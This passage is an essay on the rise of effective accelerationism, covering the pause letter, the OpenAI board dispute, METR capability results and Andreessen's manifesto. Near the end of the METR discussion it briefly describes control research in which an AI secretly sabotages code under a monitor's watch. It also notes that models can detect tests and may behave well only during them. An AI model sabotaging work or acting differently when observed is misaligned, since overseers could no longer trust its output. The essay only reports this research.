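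AI had been getting more useful for several years before ChatGPT. According to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese magazine *China Entrepreneur* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began courting Microsoft in 2018. OpenAI had an AI that played video games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, but neither impressed Bill Gates. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific ideas and answer questions about them. OpenAI's language model at the time, GPT-2, could write some summaries and just about answer questions, so researchers decided to train a larger one to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

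By the time of the first e/acc tweet in May 2022, programmers were using an AI assistant that completed their code, and a month earlier OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions. E/acc therefore began before ChatGPT but after deep learning had become useful. Verdon had worked on machine learning at Google, so he was in a good position to notice its usefulness before the public did.

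### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

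The letter was less hostile to technology than its opponents made it sound. It exempted most AI development and proposed a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Joy had to argue from machines that nobody had built, whereas the Future of Life Institute cited Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. But the letter's demand was hard to apply in practice. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not easily tell whether its own next model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

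Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within a week of the letter's date, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Elon Musk signed too, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter's date. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google continued training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it that December.

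A second statement followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its full text, a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. IT Brew (2023) noted that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed but Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, did not.

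The three chief executives could easily sign the second text, since it did not ask them to do anything. Even so, it probably did more than the letter to make e/acc's complaint believable. E/acc supporters could dismiss a nonprofit's letter as the work of outsiders, but now the people who ran the leading laboratories were saying that their own product might kill everyone. The New Atlantis says that effective accelerationists were reacting to this worry among the builders. It also reports the suspicion that the laboratories wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain the concern of Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger.

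### Whether the models or the letter made e/acc grow

If e/acc grew because AI worked, its growth should have followed ChatGPT. If it grew because it had an opponent, it should have followed the letter. The dated events are few:

| Date | AI models and warnings | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | | First tweet and founding texts |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| Early 2023 | | Andreessen talks with the founders on Twitter |
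| March 2023 | GPT-4 (14th), pause letter (22nd) | Two-hour podcast; Grimes's warning |
| May 30, 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | | Andreessen's manifesto |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman | Nightclub party; Buterin's d/acc |
| December 2023 | | Verdon has 67,100 followers |

The letter cannot have started the movement, which was ten months old by then. It probably didn't start the quarrel either. Grimes's warning that March suggests the two sides already knew about each other, whether she gave it before or after the 22nd. But most signs of the movement's wide popularity come from the second half of 2023, after the models and the warnings.

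We can't tell the two causes apart from those signs, because only 16 weeks passed between ChatGPT's release and the letter, and GPT-4 came out a week before the letter. Monthly counts of new profiles with the label might help, but nobody seems to have published any. A third possible cause is the sharp fall in venture capital from its peak, since founders who could not raise money in 2022 had good reason to like a movement that called founders heroes. The New Atlantis describes AI as a boost to morale in an industry that badly needed one.

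The most likely explanation combines the models and the warnings. Without the models, few people would have listened to the warnings, and e/acc would have had much less to complain about. Working AI therefore matters to e/acc partly because it made the AI risk movement powerful.

### The OpenAI board dispute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and capped their returns, but the nonprofit's board kept control and was supposed to put the mission first. On November 17, 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told Altman on a video call that he was fired.

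The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and replaced her with Emmett Shear two days later. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back. According to *China Entrepreneur*, Murati signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management, and Sutskever signed too. After four days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

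The board gave almost no details, and a fight between EA and accelerationism fitted what little reporters knew. Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity in Britain. Shear had called himself a doomer. Altman had released ChatGPT and was raising huge sums to build more, and he had once joked to Verdon on Twitter, "you cannot outaccelerate me". E/acc supporters celebrated his return as their victory.

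By November 27, Doctorow (2023) was attacking both movements in *The real AI fight*. He argued that they agreed about something "genuinely stupid", that language models were on their way to superhuman intelligence. He was right that they agreed, but three years of rapid progress since then have made the belief look much more plausible.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026, and many of the people involved testified under oath. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the charitable mission. Toner testified that Altman's firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" concerning honesty rather than a single cause, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. Sutskever said he had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg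 Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

McCauley cited lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. She also said he had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had let a new model skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

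This testimony needs some caution because Musk owned a competitor, his lawyers chose much of the evidence to make Altman look dishonest, and former directors naturally want to justify a decision that went badly. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether the board had been right to fire Altman. Murati is the most useful witness because she described the same behavior as the directors did, even though she did not want Altman gone. She testified that she pressed the directors for a better justification and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the firing for OpenAI, also concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust,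 not worries about product safety or the pace of development.

So the press was mostly wrong about the cause. Directors with no interest in EA might also have fired a chief executive they could not trust to tell them the truth. The board also had no chance to stop ChatGPT, the product that started the AI boom. Toner learned about it from screenshots on Twitter, and Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned that the company had released it without telling them.

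Safety still mattered to the dispute, though less directly than the headlines suggested. The directors' job was to judge whether OpenAI was serving its mission, and they could not judge a model's safety if the company misled them about how it was reviewed. McCauley said she expected the stakes to get much higher. After Altman's return, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors had less experience with it. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, and another that worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, and she left.

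The mistaken reading also suggested to investors and engineers that a few people with EA connections could nearly destroy a company worth more than $80 billion over a theory about the future. Before that week, e/acc's supporters had relied mostly on grants and open letters to argue that EA had dangerous power over technology, and afterward they had a much more persuasive story.

### Why progress supports both sides

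Better AI has not settled the argument between e/acc and the AI risk movement, because both sides predict that AI will become extremely capable and disagree about what will happen once it does.

Progress can even widen the gap between optimists and pessimists. Suppose an optimist thinks that very capable AI, once built, has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 30 percent. If both see only a 10 percent chance that anyone will build it soon, their estimates of a catastrophe soon are 0.1 percent and 3 percent, about three percentage points apart. If new results then convince both that the chance of building it soon is 80 percent, the estimates rise to 0.8 percent and 24 percent, about 23 points apart. Neither has changed their mind about how dangerous such an AI would be, but the pessimist now has a much stronger reason to want laws, and the optimist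 sees a risk of delaying far greater benefits.

In the 1990s the first probability seemed low to most people, so extropians who disagreed about the second could share an email list. The best-known evidence that the first has risen comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

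The Star reports that techno-optimists use METR's chart to argue that general AI is close, while people who fear AI use it to argue that disaster is close. The chart doesn't measure how close either one is. It covers software and AI research, not most jobs, and the writer Nathan Witkin has called METR's methods nearly useless. The chart is the optimists' favorite evidence, but it comes from the AI risk movement. METR grew out of an AI safety nonprofit and shares a building with other safety groups, and its co-founder Beth Barnes worked on safety at OpenAI. Barnes and her colleagues gave estimates from under 1 percent to about 10 percent for the chance that AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2026.

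Other results from November 2026 divide readers in the same way. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down.

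An e/acc supporter would welcome the METR estimate. But Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the same estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), and wrote that progress this fast would probably kill everyone. He concluded that companies could still choose to stop, or other people could stop them.

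Weak results are just as ambiguous. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is harder to train good judgment about which problem to work on. If this weakness lasts, it will delay both the cures e/acc hopes for and the takeover doomers fear.

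Evidence about control would do more to settle the dispute than evidence about ability. In one line of METR's research, an AI gets an ordinary assignment along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as hiding a bug in the code, while a second AI monitors it for sabotage. The pessimist ought to lower the 30 percent estimate if monitors reliably caught sabotage even as models improved, and the optimist ought to raise the 1 percent estimate if models learned to detect tests and behaved well only during them. Some of the strongest models can already detect tests, so even a good result is hard to trust.

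### Whether success has made optimists of fewer people

The e/acc label has become rarer as AI has improved, and some people think AI's success is the reason. They argue that e/acc was exciting in 2023 and 2024 because its members believed in something that others doubted. Once everyone agreed that AI mattered, believing it no longer set them apart. AI then became an ordinary part of office software, and people came to associate it with dull products and a bad job market for graduates. Programmers who had enjoyed building apps with AI found that anyone could copy their apps. Cheap Chinese models took away some of the national pride. The hackers of the early internet had lost their special standing in a similar way when the internet became commercial.

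This explains well why people stopped using a label. No one today calls themselves an internet optimist for shopping online. It also fits the longer history in The New Atlantis, in which the public adored technology companies in the early 2010s and turned against them after the 2016 election, when their products were already part of everyday life.

The argument is less convincing about optimism in general. The public was never very enthusiastic about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2023, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, up from 38 percent in December 2022, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Most of the rise in concern therefore came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, long before AI seemed ordinary. Investors moved in the opposite direction and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips. The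 argument also suggests that AI stopped at mediocre apps, which is hard to reconcile with time horizons that double every few months.

The success of AI seems to have worried some of the people who build it. In September 2026, Newsroom America relayed a report that Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower development of language models, citing safety concerns and past incidents. Three years earlier, e/acc supporters had celebrated Altman's return to OpenAI as a defeat for the people who wanted to slow AI down.

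## Andreessen's manifesto and the 1990s

Andreessen, e/acc's most famous supporter, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16, 2023, a month before OpenAI's board fired Altman. In it, Andreessen (2023) endorsed accelerationism by name and put Jezos and bayeslord on a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends. The manifesto is a natural place to look for support for the rebranding view, because Andreessen was one of the optimists of the 1990s. As a student at the University of Illinois, he helped write Mosaic, an early web browser. In 1994 he co-founded Netscape, whose stock market debut the next year set off the internet boom.

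Andreessen made his fortune in 1995 and may well still write in the style of that time. The manifesto's similarities to 1990s techno-optimism are therefore only modest evidence about e/acc as a whole, and anything new in it deserves more weight.

### Markets, abundance and heroes

Fortune (2023) counted 5,200 words, 15 parts and 113 uses of "We believe" in Andreessen's manifesto. The longest part, on markets, is roughly three times as long as the part on intelligence, where Andreessen discusses AI.

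Andreessen takes his case for markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each person knows a little about what people nearby want and can make, and no central office can collect all of it. Prices let people act on this scattered knowledge, since a shortage raises a product's price, which attracts more sellers. Andreessen concludes that central planning must fail and that the market is "a form of intelligence", as Jezos and bayeslord had written the year before.

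He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. This is a good reply to people who think inventors keep most of the gains. But the estimate doesn't subtract harm to bystanders, such as people who live near a polluting factory, and many of his opponents worry about that kind of harm.

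Andreessen thinks technology cannot cause mass unemployment, because of what David Ricardo called comparative advantage: even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. This implies that people will always have something to trade, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after the tractor arrived, yet farmers got rid of most of them because feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

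He measures abundance by falling prices. Cheap intelligence and cheap energy would each help produce more of the other, until physical goods cost as little as pencils and the population could grow to 50 billion or more. He wants to bring everyone up to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. If eight billion people used a thousand times as much, the total would be about 40 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Nuclear power wouldn't avoid this problem, so the plan makes sense only if people use most of the energy in space. Unlike Jezos and bayeslord, Andreessen doesn't derive his goals from thermodynamics, and he never mentions entropy.

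Andreessen's style is most extravagant when he describes the people who build technology. He calls them conquerors and apex predators who slay dragons and bring home the treasure. He also adapts a line from the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, whose author, the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, later supported Mussolini. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, and Andreessen replaces poetry with technology.

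The word "regulation" does not appear in the manifesto. Andreessen mentions only "regulatory capture", in which companies get regulators to protect them from competition. He accepts some government, since he wants markets to generate the money for basic research, defense and welfare. He also praises Richard Nixon's call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that central planning always fails.

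In the 1990s Andreessen was more willing to seek government intervention than in 2023, when he wrote that markets prevent monopolies. His company, Netscape, urged the government to act against Microsoft, and prosecutors later used his notes of a 1995 meeting with Microsoft as evidence.

Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) reads the manifesto as a libertarian tract about economics, and the space Andreessen gives to markets supports that reading.

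### The enemies in the manifesto

Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He blames a "demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under 12 names:

| Subject | Names in the manifesto | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to human survival, including AI | "existential risk" | 1 |
| Conduct of technology companies | "trust and safety", "tech ethics" | 2 |
| Caution in general | "Precautionary Principle", "risk management" | 2 |
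| Environment and growth | "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth", "the limits of growth" | 4 |
| Duties of companies and investors | "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" | 3 |

Only one of the 12 names, "existential risk", refers mainly to the concerns of the AI risk movement, and even it also covers asteroids and engineered viruses. A generous count would reach five by adding the four names for caution and company conduct, because people apply all of them to AI. The other seven have little to do with AI.

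He then writes 12 passages that begin "Our enemy is". The targets are stagnation, hostility to merit, statism, bureaucracy, corruption and cartels, decaying institutions, ivory-tower experts, control of speech, utopian schemes, the precautionary principle, deceleration, and Nietzsche's "Last Man", who wants only comfort. None of these passages mentions AI. "Deceleration" is e/acc's own word, but Andreessen pairs it with shrinking economies and populations. His example of harm from the precautionary principle (waiting for proof of safety) is the failure to build nuclear power plants.

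Andreessen doesn't name effective altruism or any AI safety organization. His harshest sentences about AI are in the section on intelligence, where he writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths and calls those deaths "a form of murder". 404 Media led its report with this claim, so its readers first saw the manifesto as an attack on people who want to restrain AI.

In his murder argument, Andreessen counts the people who would die during a delay but not those who might die because of haste. By the same reasoning, every company that tests a new drug before selling it is guilty of murder. But the manifesto would be nearly the same without this passage and the words "existential risk". Andreessen says the demoralization began six decades before 2023, when environmentalists were just starting to campaign against pesticides and there was no AI risk movement.

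### The essay of June 2023

Andreessen had attacked the AI risk movement much more directly four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). The essay came out on June 6, a week after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reported that he was responding to events in Washington, where he thought a "hysterical freakout" had begun. Three of the essay's 11 parts discuss the panic over AI, the motives behind it and the claim that AI will kill everyone.

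Andreessen borrows an economists' distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it harmful, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out new competitors. He also counts researchers paid to worry about AI as bootleggers. But his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes money from AI startups, so by this test readers should distrust him too.

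Andreessen also calls the AI risk movement a "cult" that resembles earlier sects awaiting the end of the world. He names Sam Bankman-Fried as one of its rich donors but does not mention effective altruism. Barbrook and Cameron had called the extropians a cult in 1995. Yudkowsky came from the extropians' email list, so the two accusations partly apply to the same group of people.

Andreessen disputes the danger itself mainly by arguing that AI is mathematics and code. It isn't alive and has no goals, he writes, so it will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. People in the AI risk movement reply that a machine doesn't need to be alive to cause harm by pursuing an objective, just as a chess program doesn't need desires to take its opponent's queen.

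The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but describes AI as mere code that doesn't want anything when he discusses its dangers. Like Andreessen, Jacobs doesn't think there is a plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits and then mostly called people names.

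Andreessen did ask one good question: what evidence would prove the doomers wrong? Researchers can't wait to see whether an extinction happens, but they can test smaller claims. METR, for example, tests whether monitors catch sabotage.

Even in this essay, he soon moved on from extinction to social media. He had sat on Facebook's board since 2008 and watched governments and activists press the company to remove hate speech and false claims. He expected the same people to control what AI could say, and he thought "AI alignment" was their name for this, though researchers who feared extinction had used the term for years. His mistake suggests that he saw the two groups as much alike.

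Andreessen agreed that AI would help criminals and terrorists, and wanted to answer them with better defenses, as Max More had in 2000. He considered Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger. In June the AI risk movement was his chief opponent, but by October it was one of many he listed. Jezos and bayeslord had instead narrowed their focus, from planners in general to doomers.

### The Californian Ideology

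*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the best-known attack on the optimism of Andreessen's youth. It appeared in the magazine *Mute*, and a subscriber posted it to the email list Nettime that December. The title alludes to Marx and Engels' *The German Ideology*, which Barbrook discussed when Schneider interviewed him in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023).

Barbrook and Cameron asked how hippies and businesspeople had come to agree. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters in Berkeley, and one man died. Some radicals of that time hoped electronic media would create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak freely. Conservatives later adopted the same technology but expected an electronic marketplace. By 1995 many people in California believed in both. This combination suited the engineers and designers whom Barbrook and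 Cameron called the "virtual class". They had good pay and unusual freedom at work but short contracts, so they had reasons to like both the counterculture and the market.

Barbrook and Cameron's most concrete objection was historical. The British government gave Charles Babbage £17,470 for his Difference Engine, a calculating machine. American taxpayers paid for most of the internet's first 20 years, and Californian chip companies joined a state-sponsored cartel when Japanese rivals threatened them. France's state telephone company built Minitel, a popular online network, and gave away the terminals. Barbrook and Cameron concluded that every successful digital economy mixes public money, private companies and amateur work.

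Their main charges compare with the manifesto like this:

| Charge in 1995 | Andreessen in 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists treat the market as a force of nature, like evolution | The market is "evolutionary", and natural selection works on ideas | Close |
| They think technology brings freedom by itself | Technology is "liberatory", and growth spirals upward forever | Close |
| They imagine themselves as pioneers on a frontier | "The technological frontier is wide open" | Close |
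| They ignore poverty and inequality | Falling prices will make everyone rich | Close |
| They want machines as obedient slaves | "All the machines work for us" | Close |
| They forget what they owe to the state | Planning always fails, though Nixon was right about reactors | Partial |
| They mix hippie ideals with business | Ambition, aggression and strength | Weak |
| They expect the nation-state to lose power | America and its allies should be strong | Reversed |

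Five of the eight charges closely fit Andreessen's manifesto. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rebranding view, because critics in 1995 chose charges broad enough to fit many admirers of markets. But Andreessen also recommends some of the people Barbrook and Cameron had in mind. His list of patron saints includes Kevin Kelly, then the executive editor of *Wired*, whom they criticized for equating Adam Smith's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution. Louis Rossetto, then *Wired*'s publisher, is also on it. He replied in the 1990s that their essay showed "a profound ignorance of economics". The list also includes Stewart Brand, who connected the counterculture with computing, and George Gilder, who wrote enthusiastic books about both capitalism and microchips.

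The charge about the state fits Andreessen's career. He worked on Mosaic at a supercomputing center that the National Science Foundation funded. In the manifesto he writes that "we invented the Internet" to solve the problem of isolation, but he doesn't mention who funded that work.

Some of these ideas were already old in the 1990s. Nettime's *The Selfishness Gene* compared Kelly's biological picture of capitalism with the social Darwinism of Herbert Spencer, which had appealed to John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie a century earlier. *That Deep Romantic Chasm* looks to the culture of computing to explain why a "quasi-religious faith in markets" seemed exciting, and uses Brand as one of its main examples.

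The last two rows are the best evidence of change. The optimists of 1995 expected governments to fade as people moved their business online. Andreessen thinks democracies with weak technology will lose to autocratic rivals. His view gives the state much more to do, because a country that wants to beat its rivals has to care where companies build their chips and who can buy them.

The mood had also changed. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the Californian Ideology had "no obvious rivals" and seemed to have triumphed completely. Andreessen begins his manifesto by complaining that "we are being lied to" about technology.

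### Censors, Luddites and doomsayers

The optimists of the 1990s had enemies, even if they expected to win. In 1998 Virginia Postrel, who edited *Reason*, published *The Future and Its Enemies*. She divided people into "dynamists", who welcome a future that nobody controls, and "stasists", who don't. Stasists could be reactionaries, who want to keep or restore an older way of life, or technocrats, who accept change as long as experts direct it. This put the nationalist Patrick Buchanan and the environmentalist Jeremy Rifkin on the same side.

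Postrel is also on Andreessen's list, and her book is probably the closest earlier match for his manifesto. Both writers rely on Hayek, prefer trial and error to expert plans, and claim that the important division is no longer between left and right. The New Atlantis quotes Jezos making a similar claim, that the old culture war was between left and right but that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". An e/acc supporter could have made most of Postrel's argument, using "decel" where she uses "stasist".

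*Wired* meanwhile fought online censorship. In February 1996 President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show "indecent" material to minors online. *Wired*'s parent company joined a lawsuit against the law, and the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow published a declaration that governments had no authority in cyberspace. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1997.

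Another part of the same law survived, and it protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and lets them delete posts they dislike. Arguments about online speech increasingly concerned what companies removed. Andreessen lists "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating what users post, among his enemies. He treats it as another form of censorship, so he sees himself as continuing *Wired*'s campaign.

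*Wired*'s writers also quarreled with people who called themselves neo-Luddites. In 1995 Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, who had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage in New York. Sale predicted that industrial civilization would collapse by 2020, and Kelly bet him $1,000 that it would not. The editor they had chosen as judge narrowly decided for Kelly, but Sale refused to pay.

Another of Andreessen's patron saints, the economist Julian Simon, won a similar bet in 1990 against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that five metals would rise in price over ten years. *Wired* profiled Simon in 1997 as "The Doomslayer", 25 years before e/acc's supporters began mocking "doomers". Sale and Ehrlich agreed in advance on what would prove them wrong, which is the question Andreessen later asked about AI. A bet on human extinction would be much harder to arrange, because nobody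 could collect if the pessimist won.

Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a far more dangerous enemy of technology in that decade than Sale. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. In the manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed in 1995, he warned that people might come to depend on intelligent machines until they could no longer turn them off. Bill Joy later quoted this passage. Kaczynski's fear was close to that of the AI risk movement, but he was a fugitive in a Montana cabin with no institute, donors or friends at the companies he hated, so the optimists never had to negotiate with him.

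Almost every enemy in the manifesto had a counterpart in the 1990s, including censors, planners, environmentalists and opponents of growth. But the decade had no counterpart to a safety researcher at a leading AI company who also believes in technology, or to a chief executive who says that his own product might kill everyone.

### What critics mean by a rebranding

The philosopher Matt Colquhoun put the rebranding view most bluntly, calling e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" in *Effective Accelerationism*, a December 2023 post on the blog Xenogothic. Colquhoun still identifies as an accelerationist in an older, left-wing sense. For left-wing accelerationists, to accelerate meant to encourage desires that capitalism produces but cannot satisfy, so that people would want something beyond capitalism.

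Colquhoun's main evidence is that e/acc has dropped this hope of revolution. He quotes Garry Tan, who objected to a video that linked e/acc to the older accelerationists. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and a centrist, and said that e/acc's core was technological optimism. This is good evidence that Tan has little in common with left-wing accelerationists. It is weaker evidence of a return to the 1990s, because a movement can abandon revolution without reviving the ideas of that decade.

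Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both e/acc and effective altruism give a philosophical gloss to Silicon Valley's old techno-utopianism and greed. She pointed out that these philosophies justify their followers' wealth, and she placed the manifesto in a series with Andreessen's essays of 2011 and 2020. In her view, he "wants to go back" to a time when people revered founders and nobody got in their way.

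The earlier essays are strong evidence, since Andreessen wrote them before e/acc existed and would probably have kept writing such essays without it. Self-interest explains investors better than it explains anonymous engineers, who stood to gain much less. White's point about going back also supports the other side of the argument. If Andreessen is nostalgic for the admiration founders used to enjoy, something has changed since the 1990s, and his manifesto is partly a reaction to that change.

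*The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) traces e/acc to a third ancestor, right-wing accelerationism. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined "accelerationism" as a name for these theories, regards e/acc as a survival of the right-wing version, with ideas from Nick Land and science fiction. He notes that e/acc treats corporations that come alive as a promise, while William Gibson's novels present them as a nightmare. He also compares accelerationism as a whole with Marinetti's Futurism. Andreessen quotes both Land and Marinetti, which is strong evidence for Noys's view.

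The Conversation makes the most direct link to the 1990s, tracing the manifesto to Brand, Kelly, Barlow and the Californian Ideology. It presents the manifesto as a sign of what their ideals had become by 2023, which implies decline more than relabeling.

These critics agree that e/acc is unoriginal but disagree about what it copies. Enthusiasm for capitalism is common to market optimism, startup culture and Land's philosophy, and the view that e/acc is a rebranding is most convincing on that point. The critics say less about e/acc's opponents. Colquhoun compares e/acc with earlier accelerationists and hardly discusses the AI risk movement. White discusses the movement at length, but mainly to argue that its quarrel with e/acc distracts people from the harm AI already does.

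### A decade of public hostility

Nadia Asparouhova, writing in The New Atlantis, instead starts the story with the public's turn against the tech industry after the 2016 election. Barbrook and Cameron had mocked the idea of a future in which everyone would be "both hip and rich". *The Californian Ideology in Ruins* (RealClearBooks, 2025) describes the Obama years, before the public's turn, as the time when that future seemed to have arrived.

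Some technologists reacted with guilt and worked to reduce misinformation or algorithmic bias, while others turned to the New Right. The economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison started "progress studies", which asks why some societies advance faster than others. Tan and others went into San Francisco politics. Asparouhova sees e/acc as part of this search for self-respect. It told engineers that they could be proud of building things, whether or not they worked on AI.

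Andreessen gave a similar history in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, recorded in June 2023. He described a decade in which critics went from dismissing the industry to calling it evil. He also had business grievances with little connection to AI risk. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, they included antitrust enforcement, new rules for cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on billionaires.

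Asparouhova's account is a problem for the rebranding view because the optimists of the 1990s faced censors and Luddites but had not lost the affection of the general public. They also didn't need to persuade their own colleagues that technology was good, whereas she describes e/acc's typical "decel" as an employee of a large technology company. An engineer in 1995 could have agreed with all of the manifesto's claims about markets and still been puzzled by its resentment.

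Asparouhova also claims that the new optimists think differently. The investor Peter Thiel distinguished "definite" optimists, who have a plan for a better future, from "indefinite" ones, who just expect it to arrive. Asparouhova considers the startup founders of the 2010s indefinite. She contrasts Google's parent company, which planned a sensor-filled district in Toronto but never built it, with GrowSF, a newer group that campaigns for shelters, subway tunnels and bike lanes in San Francisco.

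By this standard the manifesto is mostly old-fashioned. Andreessen asks for nuclear fission and fusion, but otherwise he says that technology will solve whatever problem someone brings him. Asparouhova admits that e/acc has no agenda. Most of the definite optimists she describes are outside e/acc, so they aren't evidence that e/acc is new.

Her account counts equally against the view that the AI risk movement is e/acc's defining enemy. If e/acc was a response to a general hostility that began around 2016, its supporters would have wanted something like it even if nobody had worried about AI killing everyone. Andreessen's list of enemies fits her account well, since AI risk is one of 12 targets.

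The label's later history also supports her view. Asparouhova told Marketplace's *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025) that "e/acc" was an umbrella term for several subcultures and that its use had probably peaked in 2024, giving way to a wider confidence in the industry. The AI risk movement's funding kept growing, so people who used the label mainly to oppose that movement should have had more reason to use it. But this evidence is weak, because they could keep opposing the movement without the label.

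In the same interview she said that technologists were never really libertarian and see government as a possible partner. That is hard to believe of Andreessen, who wrote "Our enemy is statism", but it fits his enthusiasm for Nixon's reactors. Barbrook and Cameron would have agreed that the industry likes government help more than it admits.

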